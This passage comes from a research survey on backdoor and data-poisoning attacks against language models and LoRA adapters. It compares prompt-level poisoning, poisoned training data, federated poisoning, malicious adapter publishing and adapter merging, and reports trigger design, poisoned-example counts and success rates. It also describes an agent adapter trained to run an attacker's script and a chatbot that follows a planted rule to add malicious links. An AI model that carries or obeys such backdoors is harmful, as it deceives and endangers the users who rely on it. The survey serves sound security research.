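The averages slightly overstate the attack's success, because they include cases where the model takes the extra step but doesn't reach the answer the attacker wanted. On competition mathematics, Llama 2 took the step in more than 80 percent of cases but gave the intended wrong answer in only 5 to 7 percent. It could solve only about a third of these problems in the first place, so it usually applied the step to a result that was already wrong.

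The attacker needs no access to weights or training data, and about twenty test questions were enough to tune the design. But the attacker must edit the user's prompt. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be a dishonest prompt-writing service or someone who intercepts the prompt on its way to the model. An attacker who can rewrite both the examples and the question could often just ask for a wrong answer. The attack makes more sense for someone who supplies a prompt template once and expects the trigger to appear later.

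Unlike a universal trigger, a poisoned template can also reduce clean utility, because the altered examples precede every question, whether or not it contains the trigger. GPT-4 lost at most about 2 percentage points of clean accuracy on any of the six tasks. Weaker models sometimes lost far more. In the worst case, Llama 2 fell from 54 to 32 percent on school mathematics. As a defense, shuffling all the words in the reasoning cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4 below 1 percent on school mathematics, but the same shuffling of clean examples cut accuracy from 91 to 54 percent.

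The attacker may not need training examples. A customised chatbot is often an ordinary model with written instructions in front of every conversation, and whoever writes them can include a rule that assigns a certain label to all messages on a certain topic. Zhou and colleagues list an attack of this kind that needs only black-box access and uses words, sentence structures or topics as triggers. Its targets were Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, but their table doesn't include success rates. The attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the rule persists across sessions and applies to everyone who uses that chatbot. For those users, the effect is much like that of a poisoned adapter, except that someone who can read the instructions can find the rule.

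All the models with measured success rates date from 2023 or earlier. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) gives a more recent example, a ChatGPT conversation in which the user tells the model to add a malicious link whenever a question contains certain ordinary words, and the model does so in its next answer. Only the user is affected, and a single conversation with an unspecified version of ChatGPT shows that the behaviour is possible but doesn't establish how common it is. Success rates on newer models could be higher or lower. Xiang and colleagues found that stronger models followed planted rules more readily, so greater ability may not protect newer models, but they may also have been trained against suspicious instructions.

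### The same backdoor in a prompt and in an adapter

A fair comparison of prompts and adapters has to use the same backdoor in both. In *Last One Standing*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to compare in-context learning, LoRA and soft prompts this way. They put a fixed trigger word in front of ordinary texts and gave them all the same false label. They tested two sizes of GPT-2 and a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights on sorting encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories, news stories into 4 and questions into 6.

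Wen and colleagues poisoned one, two or three of the four examples in the prompt for in-context learning. For LoRA and soft prompts, they used poisoning rates from 10 to 75 percent. They chose the amount of training data so that all three methods would perform about equally well without an attack, which took 200 to 300 clean examples for LoRA and 200 to 900 for soft prompts.

With LoRA and soft prompts, the attack succeeded more often as the poisoning rate rose, while performance on clean inputs fell slightly. With in-context learning, the success rate stayed close to chance at every poisoning rate and on all three models, which means the trigger had almost no effect. Chance here is about 7 percent, because the test set had 14 equally common categories and included texts that belonged to the attacker's chosen one, so even a perfect classifier with no backdoor would show that attack success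 rate.

Two differences between the studies could explain why *BadChain* reported high success rates and Wen and colleagues did not. Xiang and colleagues also got poor results when they changed only the answers, and their strongest results came from much more capable models. They cite evidence that small models mostly copy the format of the examples in a prompt, while large ones can adopt a rule from the examples even when it conflicts with what they learned in training. The results of Wen and colleagues are therefore best read as a historical finding about small models and a simple attack.

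The number of poisoned examples also differed, with at most three in a prompt and roughly 20 to 30 in the LoRA training set even at the lowest poisoning rate. Wen and colleagues suspect that the prompt contained too few examples to override the model's existing knowledge. If so, their comparison partly reflects the number of poisoned examples. The poisoning rate obscures this because 75 percent of a prompt is far fewer examples than 10 percent of a training set.

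### Whether the count or the share matters

Whether success depends on the share of poisoned examples or on their number matters most to a data-only attacker. If it depends on the share, the attacker needs a hundred times more poisoned examples when the victim has a hundred times more clean data, whereas if it depends on the number, extra clean data offers hardly any protection.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The training data mixed ordinary instructions, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions with the trigger and a compliant answer. The attack success rate depended largely on the number of poisoned examples. Varying the clean data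 from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect.

The same pattern appeared with GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. In one experiment, the trigger made the model answer English questions in German. The attack's success rate passed 80 percent at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9 percent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 percent of the largest.

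Souly and colleagues also fitted formulas to the results and estimated that the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. By that estimate, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples would require about a quarter more poisoned examples. They warn that small changes to the data could produce a different formula, but the broad pattern agrees with Manoj and Blum's theorem, in which the number of poisoned examples does not grow with the clean dataset.

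Large datasets therefore help the attacker hide. Suppose a victim reads 200 training examples chosen at random. If 90 of 1,000 examples are poisoned, the victim is practically certain to see at least one. If 90 of 100,000 are poisoned, the chance is about 16 percent. (Recognising a poisoned example is a separate problem.)

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on how the victim trains the model. On GPT-3.5-turbo, with 1,000 training examples, it rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell to a sixteenth of its highest value. The order of the examples also mattered. With Llama, the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training. When they all came first, later clean training mostly undid their effect. When they all came last, a hundred or more were enough at a constant learning rate, but the attack was much weaker if the learning rate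 shrank towards the end of training. The victim chooses both the learning rate and the order, so an attacker who controls only the data can't know whether 20 examples will be enough or 90 will be needed.

It is less certain how far these results apply to LoRA. Souly and colleagues do not state whether the Llama runs used it, and they only presume that OpenAI's service used something like it. Liang and colleagues found that LoRA, particularly at low rank, resisted the same poisoned data better than full fine-tuning did. This could raise the number of poisoned examples an attack needs, but that number might still not depend on the amount of clean data.

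A backdoor from poisoned data persists across sessions and affects everyone who uses the model, but further training can weaken or remove it. Souly and colleagues trained two poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models further on German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30 percent, though not to zero. The examples did not contain the trigger, so a defender could have used them without knowing what the trigger was. But the defender would have had to know or guess that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German. Training on ordinary clean data also removed the Llama backdoor, but this could take as many as 100,000 examples.

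These results are more encouraging than those of Luong and Chen, who found that backdoors in the base model still worked after clean LoRA training. The studies differed in training method, amount of data and kind of backdoor, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

### Poisoned data among honest participants

In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without showing each other their data. Each organisation, called a client, trains its own copy of the adapter and sends it to a server, which combines the copies and returns the combined adapter for another round. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes LoRA as the mainstream method for training large language models to follow instructions this way.

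Earlier research mostly assumed that some clients were malicious. Zhao and colleagues assume that the server and every client are honest, and that the attacker has only published poisoned examples where clients will pick them up. This data-only attacker is in a weak position because it cannot influence which client takes which example.

The experiments used ten clients, two 7-billion-parameter models, LoRA at rank 4 and two sets of quiz questions. With 10 percent of the data poisoned and spread across the clients, the attack success rate was between 93 and 99.5 percent. The rate was above 70 percent with 2 percent of the data poisoned, and levelled off near 95 percent once the poisoned share reached 6 percent. Accuracy on clean questions fell only slightly.

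The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned data was spread across clients. Zhao and colleagues also kept the poisoning rate at 10 percent and varied the number of clients with poisoned data. The attack succeeded less than 1 percent of the time with one affected client out of ten, and more than 60 percent of the time with four. If the 10 percent applies to each affected client's own data, as seems likely, then poisoned examples made up 4 percent of all the data when four clients were affected. The attack did no better in that case than when 2 percent was spread evenly over all ten clients. One client's contribution is easily lost when the server combines ten adapters, but small contributions in the same direction add up.

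Zhao and colleagues put this in the language of signals. Let Δ be the change to the shared adapter in one round. Let v be the direction that separates the average change from affected clients and the average change from clean ones. The backdoor's signal-to-noise ratio is then

BSNR = |part of Δ along v|² / |rest of Δ|²

The ratio v rises quickly early in training, peaks and then declines, because a model that has learned the trigger has little more to learn from the poisoned examples. The peak comes earlier when more clients are affected. Calculating v requires knowing which clients have poisoned data, so it helps to explain an attack but can't be used directly to detect one. Zhao and colleagues tested three defences, two of which look for a minority of unusual clients. Those two kept the attack's success near zero as long as fewer than half the clients were affected, and became ineffective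 beyond that.

This study reports poisoned examples as a share of the data, not as a count, so it can't confirm or refute what Souly and colleagues found. Repetition also makes the two studies hard to compare. Each client goes through its data once per round for 100 rounds, so the model may train on the same poisoned example about a hundred times, and even a small poisoned share could add up to a lot of exposure. In the fine-tuning runs of Souly and colleagues, the model trained on each example once.

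### How a data-only attacker protects clean utility

Unlike an adapter publisher, an attacker who controls only training examples can't tune the training or test several versions, so they can adjust only the number and content of the poisoned examples.

Poisoning only a few examples limits the damage to the model's normal behaviour. Training reduces the average loss over all examples, so if 90 out of 100,000 are poisoned, the other 99.91 percent still train the model to behave normally. Heavy poisoning can be much more harmful. Wen and colleagues left out a fourth task, which had only two possible labels, because in preliminary experiments the backdoor substantially reduced performance on clean inputs with all three methods.

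So few poisoned examples can work because the trigger is narrow. Clean data that never contains the trigger can't contradict the backdoor, as in the toy example from Manoj and Blum's analysis. If the trigger were instead a common word that appeared in 2 percent of the 100,000 clean examples, the model would see about 2,000 examples in which normal behaviour follows the word and 90 in which it doesn't. The model would probably either ignore the poisoned examples or learn to misbehave on some ordinary inputs. Zhao and colleagues did get a common adverb to work about as well as nonsense strings, but they poisoned 10 percent of the data. Real users who typed that adverb could also set off the backdoor by accident, and measuring accuracy on questions without the adverb would not reveal this.

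Souly and colleagues measured how closely compliance can depend on the trigger in one Llama model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The model complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that didn't. When the requests contained a phrase that resembled the trigger, it complied with 7 percent. The training data contributed to this precision. It always contained as many harmful questions answered with refusals as poisoned examples, so the model could learn from the contrast to comply only when the trigger was present. If the victim's data had no such refusals, the attacker could add some, but would have to place twice as many examples.

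Fine-tuning also changed the same model in ways that could easily hide a backdoor. On an easy science test, the original Llama scored 95 percent, the model fine-tuned without poison scored 50 percent, and the model fine-tuned with poison scored 75 percent. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the test's multiple-choice format, which was absent from their training data, and think the poisoned data may have helped by adding variety. The poisoned model also refused 39 percent of harmless questions that looked harmful, compared with 29 percent for the clean fine-tuned model and 6 percent for the original. With only 100 questions per test and one model of each kind, the gap between 29 and 39 percent could be due to chance. A victim who compared the model before and after fine-tuning would notice a large change and could reasonably blame the fine-tuning itself.

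An attacker limited to training examples still has to guess how many poisoned ones to use. If there are too few, the backdoor never forms, but adding more raises the chance that somebody finds one. An attacker limited to prompts can usually look at the answer and try again.

### The two attackers compared

| | Input-only attacker | Data-only attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | For a universal trigger, the gradients of the target or a similar model. For poisoned examples in a prompt, the task and a few test questions. For a planted instruction, very little | Where the victim gets training data and roughly what the task is. Not the rank, the length of training or the rest of the data |
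| Access | The user's input, a prompt template or a chatbot's instructions | Some training examples, plus a way for the trigger to reach the finished model |
| Timing | When the model is in use, often with repeated attempts | Before training, usually with one attempt |
| Persistence | Ends when the text leaves the prompt, though a saved template or instruction can last for many sessions | Stays in the weights until further training removes it, if it does |
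| Reach | People whose prompts include the attacker's text | Everyone who uses the fine-tuned model, whenever the trigger appears |
| Cost to clean utility | None for a universal trigger. From almost nothing to 22 percentage points for poisoned examples in a prompt | Small when the poisoned examples are few and the trigger is rare, but hard for the attacker to check |

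## Experiments with attackers who train and publish an adapter

An attacker who publishes an adapter chooses how it is trained, while one who can only place examples in somebody else's training data has to guess how the victim will train. In the threat model that Lelle sets out, the publisher writes the whole training set, controls every step of training, can test the adapter on any input before release, and writes its description on the hub.

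Lelle assumes that the publisher cannot change the base model's weights, interfere with the user's own software (including whatever processes the adapter's answers), or put text into a particular user's prompts. The last assumption fits awkwardly with the attack, because somebody still has to supply the trigger.

### Who supplies the trigger

Lelle's adapter screens strangers' messages for prompt injection, so the publisher can send the trigger phrase in a message. Anyone else who knows the phrase can do the same, so one attacker could share it with another.

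This route depends on details the publisher can't see. In Lelle's tests, the trigger always came at the very start of the message. An application might put a subject line or a sender's name before an outsider's text in the classifier's input, and Lelle did not measure whether the backdoor would still work.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, avoid the delivery problem by using triggers that users type themselves. They trained two adapters for Llama-2-7B, one for coding and one for maths problems, and gave each a backdoor triggered by a topic. In one version, the model gives negative answers to questions about a certain politician, and in another it mentions a different company when users ask about a particular technology company.

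The publisher still has to predict what users will ask. Somebody who loads a maths adapter may never ask it about a politician, so a backdoor that works in the laboratory could never be triggered in practice. *The Philosopher's Stone* (Dong, Xue and colleagues, NDSS 2025) explicitly assumes that the publisher knows what the adapter is for, and so knows roughly what people will type. One of the paper's adapters answers medical questions and promotes the attacker's drug when the user asks for a recommendation, which is a natural request to make of a medical adapter.

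Dong and colleagues also mention that the publisher can make the trigger more likely to appear by planting it in documents that users will give the model to process, or by recommending a certain phrasing in the adapter's description. The description gives the publisher some influence over users' prompts without access to their systems.

### How many poisoned examples the publisher needs

Lelle's main experiments used the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, with 546 clean training messages and 116 test messages. The trigger was a short citation of a numbered technical standard. Each poisoned example was a copy of a malicious message with the trigger added and the label changed to benign. The original stayed in the training set with its correct label.

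The table gives the attack success rate in percent. Figures are averages over three training runs, except where one run is marked.

| Poisoned examples | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (one run) | 6 |
| 5 | 0 (one run) | 26 |
| 7 | not tested | 66 |
| 10 | 2 (one run) | 85 |
| 15 | 31 | 96 |
| 20 | 73 | 100 (one run) |
| 23 | 92 | not tested |
| 25 | 100 (one run) | 100 (one run) |
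| 50 | 100 (one run) | 100 (one run) |

(Lelle describes 25 examples as 4.2 percent of the training set, but 25 added to 546 make 4.4 percent of the total, and 4.2 percent fits 23 examples better. The counts are safer to use.)

Ten poisoned examples had no effect on the smaller model, but with 25 the attack succeeded on all 60 malicious test messages. The larger model needed fewer poisoned examples. This is evidence against the idea that larger models will be harder to tamper with, although both models come from the same family and were tested on the same task.

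Results varied a lot in the middle of the range. The 1.5B model averaged 79 percent with 21 poisoned examples but 69 percent with 22. Lelle concludes that some malicious messages make better poisoned examples than others. That may be right, but each new run also changed the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

The variation between runs matters less to a publisher than to an attacker who gets a single attempt. With five poisoned examples on the 7B model, the three runs reached 3, 15 and 58 percent. A data-only attacker should expect something like the average, 26 percent. A publisher can train all three adapters, test them and release the one that reached 58 percent, or add ten more poisoned examples and get close to 100 percent.

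The attack was less reliable on a model from another family. Lelle trained three adapters for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, each with 25 poisoned examples. The average success rate was 71 percent. One adapter reached only about 30 percent. The other two did much better, though their scores shifted by several points when Lelle evaluated them again. An attacker who tests adapters before publishing them would notice the weak one and discard it.

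Rank also made a difference. With 25 poisoned examples on the 1.5B model, the three rank 8 adapters averaged 53 percent, each within a few points of that average. Rank 32 reached 100 percent in every run, and rank 16 did so in the run in the table. Clean accuracy hardly changed, at 96.3 percent for rank 8, 95.7 for rank 16 and 95.4 for rank 32. Rank 8 was still ample for the stated task, but the backdoor had not fully formed.

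This agrees with the finding of Liang and colleagues that low rank makes poisoned data less effective, and it comes from a current type of model instead of BERT-large. But rank 8 with 25 examples did about as well as rank 16 with 18 or 19, so a publisher who wanted to keep the rank low could probably compensate with more poisoned data. Lelle did not try more than 25 examples at rank 8. Dong and colleagues used rank 8 with far more poisoned data, and some of those attacks succeeded nearly every time.

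### What the adapter learns as its trigger

A publisher chooses the trigger phrase but doesn't fully control which part of it the adapter responds to. Lelle tested this by putting 42 phrases in front of malicious messages. Some were close variants of the trigger, some cited other kinds of authority in the same format, and some were nonsense.

With 50 poisoned examples on the 1.5B Qwen model, citations of other documents in the same series as the trigger activated the backdoor 96 percent of the time. Citations without the section number activated it 90 percent of the time. Citations of other technical authorities in the same format did so only 17 percent of the time, and a section number alone 5 percent. Apparently, the adapter had learned to respond to the series abbreviation and had largely ignored the format around it.

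This broad response developed gradually. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked about twice as often as citations of other documents in the series. With 25, the exact trigger worked every time and the other citations worked 92 percent of the time.

The same training data produced a different rule on Llama. The two successful adapters responded to the first word of the trigger, a common preposition. Phrases that began with it activated the backdoor 84 to 90 percent of the time, and other phrases 6 to 10 percent. Even a nonsense phrase worked if its first word started with the same letters, because Llama splits words into pieces and the first piece matched. The trigger in capital letters rarely worked.

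Lelle went back to the Qwen model with a longer trigger that claimed special authorisation in mostly everyday words. This time the adapters responded to a narrower range of inputs. The exact phrase worked 79 percent of the time on average, and lightly edited versions worked 58 to 70 percent of the time. Nothing except the phrase and its close variants worked more than about 3 percent of the time.

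Lelle can't yet explain why one model learned to respond to a rare abbreviation and another to a common preposition. The difference matters to the attacker because a backdoor that responds to an abbreviation will rarely go off by accident, whereas one that responds to a preposition will let through any malicious message that starts with that word. A publisher who tests for accidental activation can find it before release.

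### How the stated task shapes the attack

The publisher cares about clean utility because poor performance might expose the backdoor and would discourage people from using the adapter. Liu and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both treat a useful function as a way to attract users. Dong and colleagues make popularity one of the attacker's explicit goals, alongside a working trigger and normal behaviour when the trigger is absent, because even a perfect backdoor is useless to the attacker if nobody downloads the adapter.

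Poisoning barely reduced the accuracy of Lelle's 1.5B adapters on their stated task. Clean accuracy was 0.957 without poisoned examples and 0.948 with 50 of them, or 111 and 110 correct answers on 116 test messages. The extra error was a malicious message that the adapter failed to flag. A leaky backdoor would cause this kind of error, but one message is too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

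The Llama adapters are a possible exception. The clean ones averaged 98.0 percent. Lelle reports an average of 94.8 percent for the poisoned ones, but their three individual scores average 96.0. The loss is small, at two to four messages out of 116, but it suggests that the finding of no loss is specific to particular models and a small test, and a larger test might reveal a modest loss.

#### The mix of clean and poisoned data

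The publisher can choose any share of poisoned examples and weight them more or less heavily in the loss. A larger share makes the adapter learn the backdoor faster, but the adapter still needs clean examples to contrast with the poisoned ones. Refusals provide that contrast in the data of Souly and colleagues, and the unaltered originals of the poisoned messages provide it in Lelle's training set. Dong and colleagues warn that at a poisoning ratio of 1, the false trigger rate can exceed 90 percent.

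Liu and colleagues found that poisoned data amounting to 1 to 2 percent of the adapter's task data was enough for the attack. That is roughly 200 to 400 poisoned examples for the coding adapter, which had about 20,000 task examples, and 8 to 16 for the maths adapter, which had about 800. The maths figure is in line with Lelle's results on a model of the same size.

The unwanted company name appeared in 85 percent of answers about the chosen company with the coding adapter and in 92.5 percent with the maths adapter. Neither clean adapter produced it. These rates are all multiples of 2.5 percent, so there were probably about 40 test questions. Another language model scored how positive the answers about the politician were, from 0 to 100. The average fell from 73 to 30 with the coding adapter and from 76 to 32 with the maths adapter. Liu and colleagues do not report how often either behaviour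 spread to questions on other subjects, so the false trigger rate is unknown.

They describe the effect on the adapters' real tasks as negligible, which seems fair for coding. The base model solved 17.4 percent of the coding problems, the clean adapter 19.8 percent, and the two backdoored adapters 19.4 and 22.0 percent. The claim is weaker for maths. The clean adapter raised the score from 27.7 to 30.2 percent, but the adapter with the politician backdoor scored 29.3 percent. That 0.9-point drop is more than a third of the clean adapter's 2.5-point gain.

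#### The choice of layers

A LoRA adapter can correct only some of a model's matrices. Attention layers use query, key, value and output matrices to move information between words. Feed-forward layers then process each word's representation separately. To find out which corrections carry a backdoor, Liu and colleagues took finished maths adapters and deleted one kind of correction at a time.

| Correction removed | Answers with the unwanted company name, percent | Positivity of answers about the politician |
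|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 31.8 |
| Query | 95 | 32.6 |
| Key | 90 | 29.7 |
| Value | 75 | 63.3 |
| Output | 82.5 | 58.7 |
| Feed-forward | 35 | 68.7 |

Removing the feed-forward corrections weakened both backdoors the most, while the maths score stayed slightly above the clean adapter's. Liu and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward part plays the dominant role, and that the backdoor and the real task are largely separate. The results for the company backdoor support the claim about the feed-forward part well, but those for the politician backdoor support it less well, because removing the value or output corrections had most of the same effect.

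Lelle found a similar pattern by another method. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on 30 triggered messages while replacing the output of one kind of matrix, in a few neighbouring layers at a time, with the output from a clean adapter. Replacing the output of one of the feed-forward matrices in the later middle layers cut the attack success rate from 73 percent to 3 percent, but replacing the output of the attention value matrix never brought the rate below 47 percent. The experiment used only one pair of adapters, and the starting rate of 73 percent is puzzling because the poisoned adapter had succeeded on all 60 messages in the main test.

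Neither experiment shows that a publisher has to include the feed-forward layers to plant a backdoor. Both adapters could use all the layers during training, and the backdoor ended up mostly in the feed-forward ones. An adapter confined to attention layers might learn the same backdoor there, perhaps with more poisoned examples. Lelle lists this as an open question, so a user who accepts only attention-only adapters would be relying on an unproven defense.

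### From single labels to sentences and actions

Lelle's adapter only has to change one word of output. Dong and colleagues set a harder task, in which the adapter has to produce a normal, full-length answer that includes the attacker's content. They used three sizes of LLaMA and a Chinese-English model called ChatGLM2, and trained on about 10,000 examples in each case.

Dong and colleagues' simplest attack adds a fixed trigger to some questions and a fixed sentence with a fraudulent web address to the answers. On LLaMA, it needed far more data than Lelle's attack. With 492 poisoned examples on the 13B model, the address appeared in only about half of the triggered answers, and Dong and colleagues say the attack generally needed about 30 percent of the data to succeed. It worked better when the trigger and the attacker's sentence came at the beginning than at the end, where the model has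 to recall the sentence after a long stretch of unrelated text.

ChatGLM2 was much easier to backdoor than LLaMA. With 100 poisoned medical examples, it recommended the attacker's drug more than 92.5 percent of the time. The model, language, subject and trigger all differed from the LLaMA experiments, so it's impossible to tell which of them made the difference. Across these studies, the number of poisoned examples ranged from 25 to nearly 3,000, so there is no single figure for how much poisoned data a publisher needs.

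Dong and colleagues then tested an attack they call POLISHED, in which a stronger language model rewrites the poisoned examples so that the trigger and the attacker's content read as a natural part of the conversation. This raised the success rate on LLaMA, but on ChatGLM2 with 1 percent poisoned data it lowered the rate from above 90 percent to below 20. The rewritten medical answers rarely repeated a sentence, and Dong and colleagues suspect that a repeated opening is easier for the adapter to memorise. Wording that may help an attacker deceive readers can also make the backdoor harder to learn.

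On clean questions, which lack the trigger, the adapters produced the attacker's content less than 1 percent of the time in every setting, and usually in no more than one answer out of about 500. Thirty volunteers compared answers from clean and backdoored models. They slightly preferred the backdoored models' answers and could barely tell which was which.

Dong and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the models with GPT-3.5 on 80 questions, and took the results as a sign that the backdoored adapters had narrowed the gap. The evidence is mixed. The clean 33B adapter won 19 comparisons and lost 45. At the highest poisoning rate, one version of POLISHED won 19 and lost 38, but the other won 12 and lost 44. A safer conclusion is that GPT-4's ratings showed no serious loss of quality.

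In the same study, Dong and colleagues connected the 33B model to a computer's command line and trained the adapter to download and run a script of the attacker's choice (a harmless one in the test) when a user asked for a routine software installation. They tested 100 rewordings of the request, because real users wouldn't repeat the trigger exactly. The simple attack produced a working command in 52 percent of cases with a tenth as many poisoned examples as clean ones, 64 percent at three tenths, and 30 percent at a half. None of 100 unrelated commands triggered the backdoor.

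More poisoned data eventually made this attack less effective, and a similar attack through email also failed at the highest poisoning rate. These are single results for one agent that is now old, but they show why it helps a publisher to be able to test before release. An attacker who assumed that more poison is always better would have ended up with the weakest of the three backdoors.

### Where plain poisoning failed

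Poisoned examples and ordinary training were enough in most of the experiments so far, but Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case where they weren't in *When LoRA Betrays*. They studied adapters for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. People share large numbers of these adapters, which make the generator produce a particular object or artistic style. The attacker's adapter draws its advertised object normally, but draws something unrelated when the user puts a certain ordinary adjective before the object's name.

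An adapter trained in the standard way on a mixture of clean and poisoned pictures produced the attacker's image only 5.4 percent of the time. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two prompts. Adding the adjective barely changes the phrase's meaning, so the model represents both versions almost identically. The adapter must still draw completely different things for them, so training on one interferes with training on the other. They offer an unproven analogy between low rank and a filter that passes smooth changes and blocks sharp ones.

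Their method, MasqLoRA, adds a term to the usual loss on pictures. This term falls as the model's internal representation of the trigger moves towards the attacker's target and away from the advertised object. The trigger becomes another name for something the base model can already generate, so the adapter doesn't need to learn a new picture for it. The method also gives more weight to the poisoned pictures during the early steps of image generation, when the overall layout takes shape.

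With these changes the attack success rate rose to 99.8 percent, and on a larger version of Stable Diffusion it rose from 4.9 to 99.6 percent. The working backdoor slightly weakened the match between ordinary prompts and pictures, which scored 31.4, compared with 32.4 for a clean adapter and 32.3 after plain poisoning.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the MasqLoRA adapter for the smaller model had nearly twice as many trainable parameters as the plain poisoned one. But size is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap in success, because the gap was just as wide on the larger model, where the MasqLoRA adapter was only about 17 percent bigger.

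Lelle's results with plain poisoning were the opposite of those of Lyu and colleagues, probably in large part because their triggers differed. Lelle's phrase was unusual, and it only had to flip a label. When Lelle switched to a phrase made mostly of everyday words, success with 25 examples fell from 100 to 79 percent. A publisher who wants a trigger that blends into normal use may need more poisoned data or a purpose-built training method. An attacker who controls only the data can't use such a method, because it requires control of the loss.

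### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

There is fair evidence that, other things being equal, a backdoor is harder to plant through an adapter than through full fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues found this on BERT-large and, to a lesser extent, on a 3B model. The image experiments suggest the same. Lyu and colleagues also ran an older data-poisoning attack that changes all 860 million weights of the image generator's main network. It succeeded 75.2 percent of the time, compared with 5.4 percent for the plain poisoned adapter. The full attack did more collateral damage, scoring 28.5 for the match between prompts and pictures, against the adapter's 32.3. However, the two attacks had different designs, so this is only a rough comparison of the two ways of training.

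Dong and colleagues noticed a similar contrast in text. In earlier studies of full fine-tuning, the quality of a model's answers fell as the share of poisoned data rose. Their adapters kept their quality at every rate they tried, but needed a lot of poisoned data before the backdoor worked. They suppose that both effects arise because an adapter has fewer trainable parameters with which to change the model. This is a conjecture based on other people's experiments with full fine-tuning, and they did not run full fine-tuning themselves to check it.

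These findings seem to conflict with success rates of 99 or 100 percent mostly because the attackers had different amounts of control over the training setup. Liang and colleagues tested an attacker who has to accept the victim's setup, but an attacker who publishes an adapter can change it. Lelle's backdoor worked half the time at rank 8, and doubling the rank fixed this. Lyu and colleagues started with a success rate of 5 percent and rewrote the loss to raise it. Attackers who publish adapters need some extra time and computing power to overcome the adapters' resistance, but there's little sign in these experiments that it stops them.

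Training an adapter is also cheap. Dong and colleagues built their command-line backdoor on a single consumer graphics card, but they estimate that full fine-tuning of even a 7B model takes eight data-centre processors and hundreds of dollars. An adapter is easier to distribute, too, because it is much smaller than a full model. An attacker might therefore prefer an adapter even if full fine-tuning would plant a stronger backdoor with less data.

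The publisher can't control how people use the adapter after downloading it. Liu and colleagues tried their adapters on Llama-2-chat, a version of the base model with additional safety training. The maths adapter still improved the model's maths, but the success rate of its company backdoor fell from 92.5 to 60 percent. The coding adapter's backdoor fell from 85 to 15 percent, and the adapter made the model slightly worse at coding, so users would have no reason to keep it. A publisher can test this change of base model in advance, but not every base model, prompt format and combination of adapters that users might try.

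## Experiments with attackers who alter somebody else's adapter

Anyone who can download an adapter can also change it and upload the result. An attacker who repackages an adapter this way has its weights, its configuration file and any documentation. The configuration file lists the base model, the rank and the matrices that the adapter modifies. The attacker usually lacks the clean training examples that a publisher uses to keep an adapter working normally.

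Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, took adapters that answered commonsense questions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained them further on backdoor data, with no examples of the original task. The backdoor then worked 99.8 percent of the time, but the average score on the questions fell from 87.5 to 41.3 percent, below the 70.4 percent that the base model scored with no adapter. On a Mistral model, the same treatment lowered the commonsense score by less than a point but cut a coding score from 34.3 to 9.2 percent. A repackager can't easily predict such damage, and may not be able to measure it accurately without the original data.

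### One backdoor for many adapters

In LoRATK, the attacker trains a backdoor adapter once and merges it into other people's task adapters. Merging is a calculation on the weights and needs no data or further training of the task adapter. The attacker wants to produce infected adapters in large numbers, because one infected adapter for one task would reach few people.

The simplest successful version puts the whole backdoor in the feed-forward corrections. If the task adapter corrects only attention matrices, the two sets of corrections don't overlap, so the merged file can hold both. The idea comes from Liu and colleagues' 2024 finding that feed-forward corrections carried most of a backdoor. In the newer test, deleting the feed-forward corrections from one backdoor adapter cut its success rate from 100 percent to zero, while deleting any other kind made no difference.

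But lack of overlap can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues counted 796 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in May 2025, and 558 of them already corrected the feed-forward matrices as well as all the attention matrices. With adapters of this kind, the merge has to combine two corrections to the same matrix, but it still worked, with a commonsense score of 87.1 percent and an attack success rate of 95 percent. The worst result came from the uncommon adapters that corrected only the query and key matrices. Their commonsense score fell to 75.9 percent even though nothing overlapped. Feed-forward layers process whatever the attention layers pass to them, so two corrections can interfere without sharing a matrix.

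The table gives results, in percent, for the feed-forward version. The backdoors made the model drop its safety refusals, answer negatively or refuse harmless requests.

| Model and task | Task score before merging | Task score after merging | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, commonsense | 87.5 | 84.8 | 95.8 |
| Llama 8B, medical questions | 65.0 | 62.7 | 98.0 |
| Llama 8B, coding | 43.7 | 34.9 | 99.6 |
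| Mistral 7B, commonsense | 86.2 | 84.4 | 83.0 |
| Mistral 7B, medical questions | 60.0 | 53.3 | 98.7 |
| Mistral 7B, coding | 34.3 | 19.7 | 98.5 |

The merged adapters kept most of their function on commonsense questions, but they lost a fifth of their coding score on Llama and more than two fifths on Mistral. The two models also had different kinds of trigger, which may partly explain the gap. Merging does not fully explain the coding losses, since Llama adapters that learned coding and the backdoor together from scratch scored only 16.9 percent, even with the task data.

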